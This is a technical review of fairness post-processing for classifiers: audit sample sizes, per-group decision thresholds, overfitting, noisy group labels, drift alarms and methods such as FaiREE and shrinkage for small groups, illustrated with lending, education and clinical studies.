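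Estimates from larger groups can also be very uncertain. For a simple model of hospital readmission, Zhang and Chu measured an equalised-odds gap between races of 7.6 points, with a 95% bootstrap interval from 4.4 to 28.2. The measured value is near the bottom of the interval, which fits Lum and colleagues' finding that resampling the records exaggerates differences. In any case, an auditor who saw only the 7.6 would be far too confident in it.

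Zhang and Chu also checked whether tiny computational changes, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, could alter an audit's verdict. They counted a gap of more than 5 points as a failure. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included 5 points changed, compared with none of the other 43. When the interval includes the cutoff, even the type of computer chip may affect whether a model passes.

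### How many records are enough?

Woodworth and colleagues prove how many records are enough to tell a fair model from an unfair one. They consider two groups and call each combination of group and true outcome a cell, so there are four cells. Their test measures the gaps in TPR and FPR, takes the larger one and flags the model if it is more than half of α, the size of gap the auditor wants to detect. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the test passes a model whose true gap is zero and flags one whose true gap is α or more, provided that

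number of records > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × share of people in the rarest cell).

For a gap of 10 points and 95% confidence, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The numerator is then about 103, and dividing it by α² gives about 10,300, the number of people the auditor should expect in the rarest cell.

| Share of people in the rarest cell | Records that are enough |
|---|---|
| 25% | about 41,000 |
| 10% | about 103,000 |
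| 1% | about 1.03 million |

A cell with 1% of people is not unusual. For example, a group that makes up 10% of applicants has such a cell if one in ten of its members is truly positive. The lemma gives no guarantee for true gaps between zero and 10 points, where the test may give either result.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because Woodworth and colleagues wanted a bound that holds for any model and any population. A rougher calculation, which treats the measured rates as normally distributed and assumes the worst case of rates near 50%, requires only about 1,000 people in each cell. When the rarest cell holds 1% of the records, that means about 100,000 records in total, a tenth of the number in the table. In both calculations, the required number of records doubles when the rarest cell is half as common, and quadruples when the auditor wants to detect a gap half as large.

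A practical audit also suggests that many cases are needed. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes audits that collect cases one at a time and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Auditing equal opportunity was harder than auditing demographic parity, because only truly positive cases count. For one model, an auditor who saw only the decisions used 2,711 truly positive cases on average, and one who also saw the scores used 1,060.

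Setting thresholds needs about as much data as checking them. Woodworth and colleagues show that the number of records needed to correct a finished model's decisions grows as the number needed to detect a gap does, with the slack in place of α. They also show that this number depends on the rarest cell whatever method is used, since a lender can't learn how its rule treats people it has hardly any records of.

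Correcting thresholds after training changes only a few numbers per group, so the data needed to close the gap doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. If the lender relies only on a fairness condition built into training, the remaining gap in the population can grow with the complexity of the models it chooses from, because a flexible model has more ways to match the chance features of its training data. This is why Woodworth and colleagues' method ends with a correction after training.

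## Do equalised error rates hold up on new data?

The exact method gives every group the same error rates on the calibration data, but a gap may appear on new data. The thresholds may have fitted chance features of the calibration data, the model may behave differently on people it has not seen, or the test may include too few people to measure the gap reliably. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, which used a few large groups, the thresholds held up well on held-out data. Results on smaller and messier data are mixed.

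### One tool, eight evaluations

Narla ran the most direct test of Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, census income, law school, consumer loans, farm loans, health care use and student grades, and two of them used the same law school records. Narla trained logistic regression, gradient boosting and random forest models for each evaluation, but adjusted the random forests in only five. The tool chose thresholds on the records used to train the models, once for demographic parity and once for equalised odds. Narla then measured the gaps between groups on separate test records, before and after the adjustment.

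The table shows the equalised-odds gap on the test records, in percentage points.

| Data and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, six races | 70.1 → 65.4 | 68.6 → 73.1 | 100 → 65.9 |
| Census income, race | 72.8 → 31.4 | 73.2 → 83.6 | 76.7 → 41.7 |
| Law school, two races | 54.3 → 6.0 | not run | 52.8 → 0.7 |
| Law school, second run | 54.3 → 6.1 | 52.4 → 47.2 | 51.8 → 1.6 |
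| Student maths, sex | 20.4 → 18.8 | 26.3 → 18.0 | 31.4 → 11.4 |
| Health care use, race | 3.4 → 3.0 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 5.6 → 3.9 |
| Consumer loans, income quarter | 3.8 → 4.7 | not run | 5.3 → 4.9 |
| Farm loans, business type | 0.5 → 4.7 | not run | 7.3 → 17.7 |

Fifteen of the 21 gaps shrank. Of the 14 that started above 20 points, 12 shrank, but only four fell below 10 points. All four came from the law school data, which has just two groups.

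Narla's main counts are of demographic parity gaps. The tool reduced 9 of the 14 gaps that started above 20 points but widened 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap first and adjusting the thresholds only if it is large.

The evidence that adjusting small gaps does harm is weak. The three gaps that widened did so by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and a gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink. The tool also changed what the decisions were optimised for. The original models used the standard cutoff of 50%, while the tool maximised balanced accuracy, which gives as much weight to a rare outcome as to a common one. About 5% of farm-loan borrowers defaulted. The gradient-boosting model originally predicted default for about 2% of borrowers, and after the change for 16% to 19%, depending on the type of business. A model that flags only 2% of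 people can hardly have a large gap between groups. Separating the effect of this change from that of the fairness condition would require maximising balanced accuracy without the condition, and Narla did not run that comparison.

### When a group has one member

Narla looked for an explanation for the five large gaps that grew, and found one for each. Four of them were in the COMPAS and census data, where a few tiny groups determined nearly every result. The COMPAS test data had 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The census test data had 20,000 people, but one group had five members and another 25. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records removed only eight people from the first dataset and 30 from the second. The demographic parity gaps then looked very different:

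| Data and model | All groups | Groups of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 56.8 → 71.4 | 20.2 → 16.3 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 85.7 → 57.1 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Census, logistic regression | 30.1 → 34.8 | 30.1 → 11.4 |
| Census, random forest | 29.0 → 19.3 | 27.6 → 17.7 |
| Census, gradient boosting | 30.2 → 37.3 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

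With this change, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank, so the measurement had at least partly failed. The same eight people produced the 100-point gap in the first table, and without them the gap falls to 29.6 points.

The check does not show that the thresholds worked for the tiny groups, because a test on one person is too small to tell. The tool probably had very few training records for these groups too, so their thresholds may also have been poor. In the larger groups, gaps of 8 to 20 points remained, although the tool had reduced them to zero on the training records.

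### Choosing thresholds on the model's own training records

The fifth gap that grew was for the random forest on the student data, where the thresholds failed. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which can fit its training records almost perfectly. Narla's forest classified every student in its training data correctly, so its scores for those students were much more clear-cut than its scores for new ones.

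Suppose that 60% of group M and 40% of group N in the training records are truly positive, and that the forest scores every positive above 0.6 and every negative below 0.4. To approve 50% of each group, the tool has to refuse a sixth of M's positives and approve a sixth of N's negatives. It might use cutoffs of 0.7 for M and 0.3 for N. New people mostly score between 0.3 and 0.7, because the forest wasn't trained on them, so the lender refuses most of group M and approves most of group N. The gap in approval rates was zero on the training records, but on new people it is large and favours N rather than M.

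With equalised odds, the tool may do almost nothing, because on the training records any cutoff between 0.4 and 0.6 gives every group a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, so there is no gap to close. The law school results fit this explanation, as the gap for the random forest barely changed, while the other two models ended with gaps of 6 points or less on the same data.

Narla then trained the forest on three quarters of the training records and chose the thresholds on the remaining quarter. The demographic parity gap for students fell from 23.5 points to 0.7, whereas reusing the training records to choose the thresholds had raised it to 36.3. On the health care data, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 3.7, whereas reusing the training records had raised it to 25.3.

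The 0.7-point gap is partly luck. There were only 395 students, so if Narla tested on a fifth of them, as with COMPAS, the test set had about 40 of each sex. With groups that small, the measured gap would average about 9 points even if the true approval rates were equal. The improvement from 36.3 points is still much too large to be chance.

For logistic regression and gradient boosting, setting thresholds on held-back records led to smaller improvements than reusing the training records in all four comparisons. These models memorise less of their training data, so reusing it does less harm, and it gives the tool four times as many records to set thresholds on. Fairlearn's documented examples also reuse the training records, which is reasonable for a simple model but risky for one that classifies nearly all its training records correctly.

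The study has other weaknesses. Narla worked alone and tested one toolkit with one random seed, so the results don't show how much the gaps would vary between runs. Counting the law school data only once changes 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on which run is left out. The test with held-out thresholds covered only two datasets and only demographic parity, so it supports the explanation for the equalised-odds results but does not prove it.

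### Thresholds from 1,000 records

Thresholds can also miss their target when the model does not memorise its training data. Li and colleagues tested FairBayes, the earlier method that uses the binary search described above, on two kinds of simulated data with 1,000 records each. The data had two groups, and the smaller one had about 120 people whose true label was positive. The aim was to keep the gap in TPR between the groups within a chosen limit.

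| Limit on the TPR gap | Average gap, first kind of data | Average gap, second kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| 12 points | 14.9 | 32.0 |
| 16 points | 17.0 | 32.4 |

The average gap on test data was above the limit every time. In the second kind of data, one run in twenty had a gap of more than 67 points, even with the strictest limit. Relaxing the limit should not reduce accuracy, but on the first kind of data accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.6% as the limit rose from 8 to 16 points.

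Chance differences among 120 people probably don't fully explain why the thresholds failed here, especially for the second kind of data. Li and colleagues point out that the theory behind FairBayes assumes the lender knows the whole population. They also made the data hard on purpose, with 60 to 80 features and many extreme values, so the scores may have been poor.

Li and colleagues also ran the equalised-odds method of Hardt and colleagues, which is designed to remove the gaps entirely, on the same data. The average gap was about 6 points for the TPR and 4 to 5 points for the FPR. These gaps were smaller than those of FairBayes on both kinds of data, but the method's decisions were correct only 47% and 38% of the time. Li and colleagues' method, FaiREE, which allows for sampling error when it picks thresholds, kept the average TPR gap well within every limit.

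### Models that look fair on their own training data

Memorisation causes a similar problem when researchers build the fairness condition into training. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on COMPAS records with several fairness penalties. With every penalty, the gap between groups was larger on new people than on the training records, especially when there were few records. With some penalties, this difference was twice as large as with ordinary training.

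Their theory explains which datasets are most at risk. For equalised odds, replacing one record can change the measured gap by at most

2 / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and true outcome. (They add the TPR gap and the FPR gap together.) One record can matter by up to 9 points if *n* is 20, but only by 0.1 points if *n* is 2,000. The expected difference between the gap on new data and the gap on the training data is then at most about

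√(2 × number of records × *I*) / (*n* + 2).

Here *I* is the mutual information between the trained model and its training records, which is high if the model has memorised them. Halving the size of the smallest combination roughly doubles the limit.

This fits the earlier point that a few cutoffs have less room to overfit than a whole model. But the failure Laakom and colleagues observed was in the model. They did not test thresholds, and they studied only two groups at a time.

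Networks learn from small batches of records, and Laakom and colleagues also found that drawing half of each batch from each group was an easy improvement. With 2,500 COMPAS records and one of the penalties, it cut the demographic parity gap between men and women on test data from 2.6 points to 0.3. With only 250 records, it cut the gap from 5.6 points to 4.2.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied networks large enough to fit every training record. They used MinDiff, a training penalty from Google's TensorFlow toolkit that pushes the groups towards the same TPR. Once a network classifies every training record correctly, each group's TPR on those records is 100%, so the penalty has nothing left to correct.

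In one test, the networks predicted whether celebrities in photos had blond hair. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and ordinary networks missed a much larger share of blond men than of blond women. In a small network, MinDiff reduced this gap from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the largest network, the gap fell only from 42.5 to 41.6 points.

Veldanda and colleagues then gave men and women separate thresholds. They used photos that the network had not trained on to search a grid for the pair with the fewest errors that kept the gap within 10 points. For the largest network without MinDiff, the test error rose from 5.0% to 5.8%. With MinDiff, the error after setting thresholds was 6.1%, or 4.7% when they stopped training before the network memorised the photos.

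Separate thresholds offered a way around the training method's failure because Veldanda and colleagues chose them on fresh data. However, their main results compare test errors, so they show how the thresholds affected error but not how closely the 10-point limit held on the test photos. Their validation set had only about 180 blond men, which would put the standard deviation of the men's true positive rate at about 3 points.

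*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026), another image study, measured more directly whether thresholds carry over. It used photos of water birds and land birds, and prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels that should include the right one for 90% of images. With one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's lists included the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of water birds photographed on land. Each group combined a true label with a background, so the 51% figure is much like a TPR.

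Octadion and colleagues then set a separate threshold for each of the four groups. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the worst group's rate averaged between 86% and 88%. The small shortfall from 90% is about what chance would produce, since the worst of four noisy rates is usually below their average. The choice of training method changed the worst group's rate by up to 36 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate thresholds.

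### Wrong or missing group labels

Lenders often don't know people's race or sex for certain, and may guess it from a name or rely on inaccurate records. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) asked what happens if some group labels in the calibration data are wrong but the lender knows each new applicant's true group.

Random mistakes in the group labels make two groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects too little. Suppose the TPR is 90% in group A and 60% in group B, the groups have equal numbers of good borrowers, and 20% of the group labels in each are wrong. The lender then measures TPRs of 84% and 66%. To close the measured gap, it refuses a random 21% of the people it would otherwise approve in group A. That group's true TPR falls to 71%, which leaves a gap of 11 points, down from 30. If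 half the labels were wrong, the groups would look identical and the lender would change nothing.

Awasthi and colleagues proved that, for a yes-or-no model and two groups, equalising the odds with wrong labels never widens either gap if two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, whether the label is wrong has nothing to do with the model's decision.
- The shares of wrong labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100%, and neither group's labels are all wrong. This must hold separately for truly positive and truly negative people.

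If either condition fails, the method can make the gap larger.

The second condition is easy to meet, but the first may not be. For example, a lender might guess race from an applicant's neighbourhood and also use the neighbourhood in the credit score. Awasthi and colleagues tested this kind of problem by changing the labels only of people the model had misjudged. On census income data, the gap grew sharply even with a moderate share of wrong labels.

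Awasthi and colleagues also tried guessed labels with a model that predicted drug use from survey data on 1,885 people. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores, and 40% of the guesses were wrong. For amphetamine use, the TPR gap fell from 8.5 to 7.6 points and the FPR gap from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the FPR gap rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute this rise to the small samples, because the gap also grew when they used the true gender labels.

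They did not analyse errors in new applicants' group labels, which would give people the wrong group's threshold. Labels can also be missing. In the Canadian college data behind *Fairness Theatre*, only 47% of students had a record of whether they were the first in their family to attend college. The researchers left this attribute out of their fairness analysis, so they could not check it for gaps.

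### Warning systems in a college and in clinics

*Fairness Theatre* simulated a college that buys its early warning system from a vendor and can adjust only the system's output. The researchers built a model to predict which students would finish their programme, then tested six fixes on 42,138 students whose records they had not used to train the model or set up the fixes. A "positive" is a prediction of success, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts.

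One fix gave each group its own threshold so that the college would predict success for half of every group. This carried over well to the test students, with predicted success rates between 47.6% and 50% for women, men and students of unknown gender, compared with 45% to 88% before. But half was a poor target. The TPR fell from 97% to 59% for women and from 93% to 64% for men, so the system flagged about four in ten of the students who would have succeeded anyway. It flagged about half of all students, while advisers typically have time for 8% to 25%.

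Two other fixes helped the wrong group. As the researchers implemented them, both treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged, although the model already predicted success for them more often. One widened the gap in positive predictions between international and domestic students from 16 to 21 points. More data would not have corrected this, because the mistake was the rule that the smallest group is the disadvantaged one.

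For the 42 students of unknown gender in the test data, the same fix raised the TPR from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student out of 18. The system also missed three more struggling students in that group.

Results for separate thresholds are stronger in clinical models, but they come only from simulated patients. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 conditions, three times. They chose a threshold for each type of insurance on one part of each dataset and tested the thresholds on another, requiring overall accuracy to stay at or above 96% of its original level. The equalised-odds gap shrank in all 48 runs, by 28.5 points on average. Recalibrating the scores for each group reduced the gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28.

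Large gaps remained. For diabetes, the average gap fell from 54 points to 24. The accuracy requirement, an approximate search and small groups may all have contributed to the remaining gaps. The simulation probably also favours thresholds, because Roy and colleagues created much of the disparity by inflating some measurements for disadvantaged patients, and a separate cutoff can easily offset scores that are too high across a whole group.

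*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) used real records from US patients who received medication for opioid addiction and left treatment between 2015 and 2019. The models overestimated the risk that Black patients would stop treatment early. The researchers tried reweighting the data, adding a fairness condition to the training, and adjusting thresholds. These methods narrowed particular gaps, but they often raised error rates for other groups or made the model worse overall. These findings are less encouraging than those from simulated patients, but they cover all three methods together, so they are weaker evidence about thresholds alone.

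### When the population changes

Thresholds that equalise error rates at launch can stop doing so later. In the earlier illustration with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 0.66 gave group F a TPR of 80%. If group F's truly positive applicants score 0.3 lower on average next year, the same threshold gives a TPR of 71%. Groups E and G stay at 80%, so a 9-point gap opens even though the system hasn't changed.

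Some changes do not affect error rates. If more members of group F become good borrowers but the score distributions of good and bad borrowers stay the same, the TPR and FPR do not change. Demographic parity is more fragile, because the lender's approval rate also depends on the base rate. Most tests on held-out data miss changes of either kind. *Fairness Theatre*, for example, split its students at random, so the test students came from the same years as the others.

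A user can watch for drift with CUSUM, a method that adds up small excesses over time. In Narla's version, each check adds the amount by which the demographic parity gap exceeds 11 points, and an alarm sounds when the total passes 10. A steady gap of 16 points would trigger it at the third check. Narla simulated a drift in which each gap moved 60% of the way back to its original size. Nine of the 21 adjusted models triggered the alarm within two checks of launch, before any drift, because their gaps had never been small enough. Another five triggered it seven or eight checks after the drift began, and seven never did.

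Roy and colleagues tested a similar alarm for equalised odds, using 1,200 simulated patients in each check. At their main setting, it missed eight real changes and sounded 27 false alarms. These mistakes depended much more on the random set of patients than on the disease, so an alarm level that suits one population may be wrong for another.

Both studies used artificial drift, so they test the alarms but don't show how quickly gaps return in practice. Monitoring error rates is slower than monitoring approval rates because the user has to wait for the true outcomes. A lender may not know for years whether a borrower will repay a loan.

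## What can be done when a group is too small?

Thresholds fail on new people for two main reasons. The model may have memorised the records on which the lender chose the thresholds, and choosing them on fresh records solves that problem. Or a group may have too few records, in which case the lender has to find more, borrow information from other groups, tolerate a larger gap or give up on a separate threshold. Borrowing replaces a noisy threshold with a steadier one that is somewhat wrong on average, so the lender has to judge which error is larger. The examples below use a target TPR of 80%.

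### Splitting the records three ways

The lender trains the model on one part of its records, chooses the thresholds on a second part and tests them on a third. It should split each combination of group and outcome separately, so that a small group doesn't end up almost entirely in one part by chance. It should also keep all of a person's records in the same part.

With this split, the Beta formula for the error of a threshold holds no matter how much the model has memorised its training data, but each part is smaller. Suppose a group has 200 records, 40 of them truly positive, and the lender uses 60% for training, 20% for thresholds and 20% for testing. The threshold then depends on eight truly positive people, and the standard deviation of the group's TPR is 12.6 percentage points.

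In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) recalibrated scores for 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset and varied the share of the training data held back for this. For a simple neural network on US mortgage data, holding back 40% gave the worst-off group its best calibration, while holding back 10% gave the best overall accuracy. The two choices differed by about 2% in accuracy. Setting one threshold per group takes less data than recalibrating the whole score, so a lender can probably hold back less than 40%.

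If a lender buys a model that the vendor trained on other people's records, the lender needs to split its own records into only two parts, one for setting the thresholds and one for testing them.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets the lender use the same records for training and for thresholds without the problem of memorisation. It works like this:

1. Set aside the test records and divide the rest into five equal parts.
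2. Train five models, each on four of the parts, and use each model to score the part it did not see.
3. Put the scores together, so that every record has a score from a model that never saw it, and choose the thresholds on them.
4. Train the final model on all five parts and use it with those thresholds.

In the example, the threshold now depends on 32 truly positive people instead of eight, and the standard deviation falls to about 6.9 points. The lender has to train six models, which may be expensive for a large neural network and is impossible if a vendor supplies the model. The guarantee is also weaker, because the thresholds come from the scores of five models and the lender applies them to a sixth. If the training method gives quite different scores each time, the thresholds may not suit the final model. The lender could detect this from the test records in the large groups but not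 in the small ones.

### A minimum group size

A simple rule is to give a group its own threshold only if it has enough truly positive people, and to use the shared threshold otherwise. The Beta formula gives a way to choose the minimum. For a standard deviation of *s*, a group needs

τ(1 − τ) / *s*² − 2

truly positive people, where τ is the target TPR. With a target of 80%, that is 14 people for a standard deviation of 10 points, 62 for 5 points and 176 for 3 points. Equalised odds needs the same calculation for truly negative people. A cutoff on the total number of records, such as the 30 that Narla used to clean up the measurements, can let through a group with only three positives.

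The rule prevents a group from getting a threshold based on noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the shared threshold will give the group a TPR near the target. The shared threshold is better only if it brings the group's TPR closer to the target than the group's own threshold typically would. For a group with 15 positives, the TPR from its own threshold has a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so the shared threshold is better if it gives the group a TPR between about 70% and 90%. With 150 positives, the range is only about 77% to 83%.

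### Merging groups

The lender can also combine small groups and choose one threshold for all of them. Suppose two groups have *n* positives each, and their TPRs differ by *d* at any threshold they share. Merging halves the sampling variance, but one group ends up *d*/2 above the target and the other *d*/2 below. The merged threshold has the smaller typical error if *d* is less than about

√[2τ(1 − τ) / *n*].

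With 20 positives in each group, merging the groups helps if their true positive rates differ by less than about 13 percentage points. With 200 in each, the difference has to be below 4 points.

The lender doesn't know *d* and can't measure it from groups small enough to need merging. It therefore has to choose which groups to merge on other grounds, such as whether neighbouring age bands have similar credit files. Labels such as "Other" are a poor guide, because they combine people who don't fit the larger groups and who may have little in common with each other. The lender should also decide on the mergers before it sees the error rates. Otherwise it can remove a gap from the report by merging a badly treated group with a well treated one.

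### Pulling a threshold towards the shared one

A minimum size makes an abrupt change, so that a group with 61 positives gets the shared threshold and one with 62 gets its own. Shrinkage, which statisticians also call partial pooling, makes the change gradual:

threshold = *w* × group's own threshold + (1 − *w*) × shared threshold, with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*).

*n* is the number of truly positive people in the group, and *m* is the value of *n* at which the two thresholds have equal weight. The best value of *m* depends on how much the groups really differ. If σ is the standard deviation of the groups' true TPRs at the shared threshold, *m* is about τ(1 − τ) / σ². The correction from Lum and colleagues gives an estimate of σ. For example, if the measured TPRs have a variance of 41 squared percentage points and sampling alone would produce 25, the remaining variance is 16 and σ is 4 points.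 With a target τ of 80%, *m* is about 100.

Suppose the shared threshold is 0.60 and three groups' own records all suggest 0.50. The groups have 15, 150 and 1,500 positives.

| Positives | Weight on own threshold | Threshold used | Typical error, own threshold | Typical error, shared threshold | Typical error, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13% | 0.587 | 9.7 points | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |
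| 150 | 60% | 0.540 | 3.2 points | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,500 | 94% | 0.506 | 1.0 point | 4.0 points | 1.0 point |

The last three columns give the typical distance between the group's true TPR and the target. These are calculations, not experimental results, and they assume that the TPR changes roughly in proportion to the threshold over this range.

Blending helps the middle group most. It changes almost nothing for the largest group, and for the smallest it is barely better than the shared threshold, because 15 people provide little information however the lender uses it. The smallest group also keeps 87% of any real gap. The lender can reduce the remaining gap by pulling the group towards a more similar one, such as pulling young Hispanic women towards all Hispanic women instead of all applicants.

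For equalised odds, the lender can blend a small group's ROC curve with the overall curve. At each threshold, it averages the group's TPR and the overall TPR using one weight, and the two FPRs using another weight that depends on the number of negatives. It then applies the exact method to the blended curves. Blending also reduces the tendency of small groups' curves to look too good.

### Allowing more slack

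If the lender can't make the thresholds more precise, it can promise a wider limit on the gap in error rates between groups. Ten groups with 50 positives each had a real gap of about 17 percentage points on average, even though their thresholds exactly equalised the error rates in the recorded data, so a promise to keep the gap within 5 points would not have been credible.

But the larger allowance applies to every group, including those with enough data for a tighter limit, and it can leave the fairness condition with no effect, as 15 points of slack did in the earlier illustration. A lender can instead set a tight limit on differences between large groups and a looser one on comparisons that involve a small group. Cruz and Hardt's linear program can do this if the slack *r* can differ between pairs of groups.

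### FaiREE

FaiREE, the method of Li and colleagues, calculates how likely a pair of thresholds is to break the limit and discards pairs that are too likely to break it. The user supplies a model, a set of fresh labelled records, a slack α and a failure probability δ. For equal opportunity with two groups, the method has three steps.

1. **Scoring.** FaiREE scores the records and sorts them separately for each combination of group and true outcome. Only the scores of truly positive people can become thresholds.
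2. **Finding safe pairs.** It considers pairs made of the *k*th-lowest positive score in one group and the *j*th-lowest in the other. It draws 1,000 values from the Beta distributions of the two TPRs to estimate the probability that the two TPRs differ by more than α, and keeps the pair if the probability is at most δ.
3. **Choosing by error.** For each remaining pair, it estimates the share of wrong decisions by counting the positives below the thresholds and the negatives above them. It picks the pair with the lowest estimate.

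Suppose both groups have 100 positives, the lender sets each group's threshold at the 20th-lowest score among its positives, and α is 10 points. The TPRs are equal in the data, but the probability that the true ones differ by more than 10 points is about 7%, so the pair fails if δ is 5%. With 150 positives in each group and thresholds at the 30th-lowest scores, the probability is about 3% and the pair passes.

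The number of possible threshold pairs is the number of candidate thresholds in the first group multiplied by the number in the second. To save time, Li and colleagues use a formula for the best possible fair rule, which gives one matching threshold in the second group for each threshold in the first. The number of pairs to check then grows in proportion to group size rather than its square.

#### The minimum count

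No pair can pass if the groups are too small. Li and colleagues show that FaiREE needs at least

log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

truly positive people in each group, rounded up. With a slack of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, that is 72. Equalised odds replaces δ/2 with δ/4, which gives 86 positives and 86 negatives per group.

Having 72 positives in each group ensures that at least one pair passes, but with exactly 72, the only pairs that pass are extreme ones that refuse or approve nearly all truly positive people. These pass because two groups with TPRs both close to 0% or both close to 100% can't differ by much. A TPR in the middle of the range varies more, so pairs there need far more data to pass. The last column of the table uses a normal approximation for two groups of equal size.

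| Slack | Minimum positives per group | Positives per group for a TPR near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 183 | about 3,070 |
| 5 points | 72 | about 490 |
| 10 points | 36 | about 120 |
| 15 points | 23 | about 50 |

If one group is much larger than the other, the smaller one needs only about half the number in the last column.

The failure probability δ applies to each pair separately, but FaiREE picks one pair out of many, and that pair may look good only by luck. To guarantee the final choice, Li and colleagues divide δ by the number of pairs left. If 100 pairs are left, each must meet a limit of 0.05% instead of 5%, and the minimum count rises from 72 to 162.

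#### How it performed

In Li and colleagues' tests, FaiREE kept the TPR gap within the limit in about 95% of runs or more at every level of slack, on the two kinds of simulated data where FairBayes had missed its targets. The strictest limit reduced accuracy on the first kind of data to 62.1%, compared with 66.9% when the slack was 16 points. On census income data with men and women as the groups, accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 84.7% for slacks from 7 to 14 points. The equalised-odds version was less stable on the census data, with 84.5% accuracy at a slack of 10 points but only 51.2% at 7.

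On a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, which looks like the strongest evidence for small samples, FaiREE probably came close to approving everyone. Its average TPR gap between men and women was 2.0 points, with a limit of 7, while FairBayes had an average gap of 12.6 points. A measured gap of 2 points is surprisingly small for a test set of 200 people, unless nearly all good customers are approved. FaiREE's accuracy was 71.7%, and approving everyone would be about 70% accurate because about 70% of the customers in this dataset are good risks.

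#### More than two groups

Li and colleagues say that their analysis extends to attributes with more than two values, but they give formulas and experiments only for two groups. To extend it, a lender could take the matching rank in every group for each target TPR, repeatedly draw one TPR from each group's Beta distribution, and count how often the highest exceeds the lowest by more than α.

However, each group must be larger when there are more groups, because the difference between any two can exceed the limit. A cautious version of the formula therefore replaces δ/2 with δ/(*K*(*K* − 1)) for *K* groups. With the slack and failure probability both 0.05, the minimum rises from 72 for two groups to 125 for six and 218 for sixty. For a TPR near 80%, six groups of equal size need about 1,040 positives each, roughly twice as many as with two groups.

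### What a guarantee costs in accuracy

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, reach a similar guarantee by a different method. They calculate a margin ε for sampling error and require the observed gap to be at most α − ε. They start with the model's ordinary cutoffs and move them apart by a single number, λ, using the smallest value that meets this limit.

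With 200 positives in each of two groups, a simple 95% margin for the difference in TPR is about 7.8 points. A lender that wants to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points therefore has to keep the gap in its data to 2.2 points, and this stricter target reduces accuracy. With 50 positives in each group, the margin is 15.4 points, so the lender can't guarantee a gap of at most 10 points even if its data show no gap.

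Hou and Zhang show that the extra error due to the margin is roughly ε multiplied by the size of λ, so it is largest where fairness already requires a big change to the cutoffs. They also prove that if the slack is smaller than about the size of the margin, any method with such a guarantee will, for some populations, make noticeably more mistakes than the best fair rule. In that case a better algorithm would not help, so the lender needs more data or more slack.

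The size of λ stays within a fixed bound if the lender knows each applicant's group. If the lender doesn't know the group when making the decision, λ can be as large as 1/α, which makes a strict limit much more expensive.

Hou and Zhang's formula for ε is far too cautious to use directly. Under it, a single group with 35,000 positives adds about 100 points to the margin, so the method would find no valid thresholds in nearly all real applications. They say they did not look for the tightest value, and that the important point is that ε shrinks with the square root of the number of records. They also extend the framework to more than two groups, where the method searches over one number per group.

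### Adjusting many overlapping groups in turn

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, give an iterative method for many groups that may overlap. For yes-or-no decisions, it starts with one threshold for everyone and then repeats two steps:

1. Look for a group whose error rate misses its target by more than the tolerance.
2. Raise or lower the threshold by a small fixed amount for everyone in that group.

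The method stops when no group misses the target. A person's threshold is the shared one plus the adjustments for all the groups they belong to. If the method subtracts 0.05 for women and 0.03 for people under 25, a young woman's threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.52. These adjustments come from the records of all women and all young people, so her threshold can be fairly reliable even if the lender has very few records of young women.

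The guarantee requires a lot of data because each round uses fresh records. The number of rounds and the number of records per round both grow with 1/α², where α is the tolerance, so the total grows with about 1/α⁴. Reducing the tolerance from 10 points to 5 takes about 16 times as many records. The number of groups matters much less, because for a fixed list of groups the total grows only with the logarithm of their number.

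Zhang and colleagues' condition also weights each group's error by the group's share of the population. If a group makes up 1% of people, its error rate can miss the target by 100 percentage points and add only 1 point to the measure. The user can give small groups more weight, but the method then needs more rounds and more data. The paper's applications are text generation, image segmentation and hierarchical classification, so it doesn't show how the method would perform for a lender with small demographic groups.

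### Acting only on gaps that the data support

Another approach is to correct a gap only if it is too large to be explained by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measures what it calls the significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. If a group's TPR is 12 points below everyone else's and the interval runs from 3 to 21, the excess is 3 points. If the interval runs from −5 to 29, the excess is zero because the interval contains zero.

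The paper's method, SAFER, adds a penalty during training for the part of each group's gap that exceeds about 1.96 standard errors, so that training doesn't reduce accuracy to remove gaps that may be noise. It also applies a small penalty to every gap, because otherwise training stalls as gaps approach that threshold.

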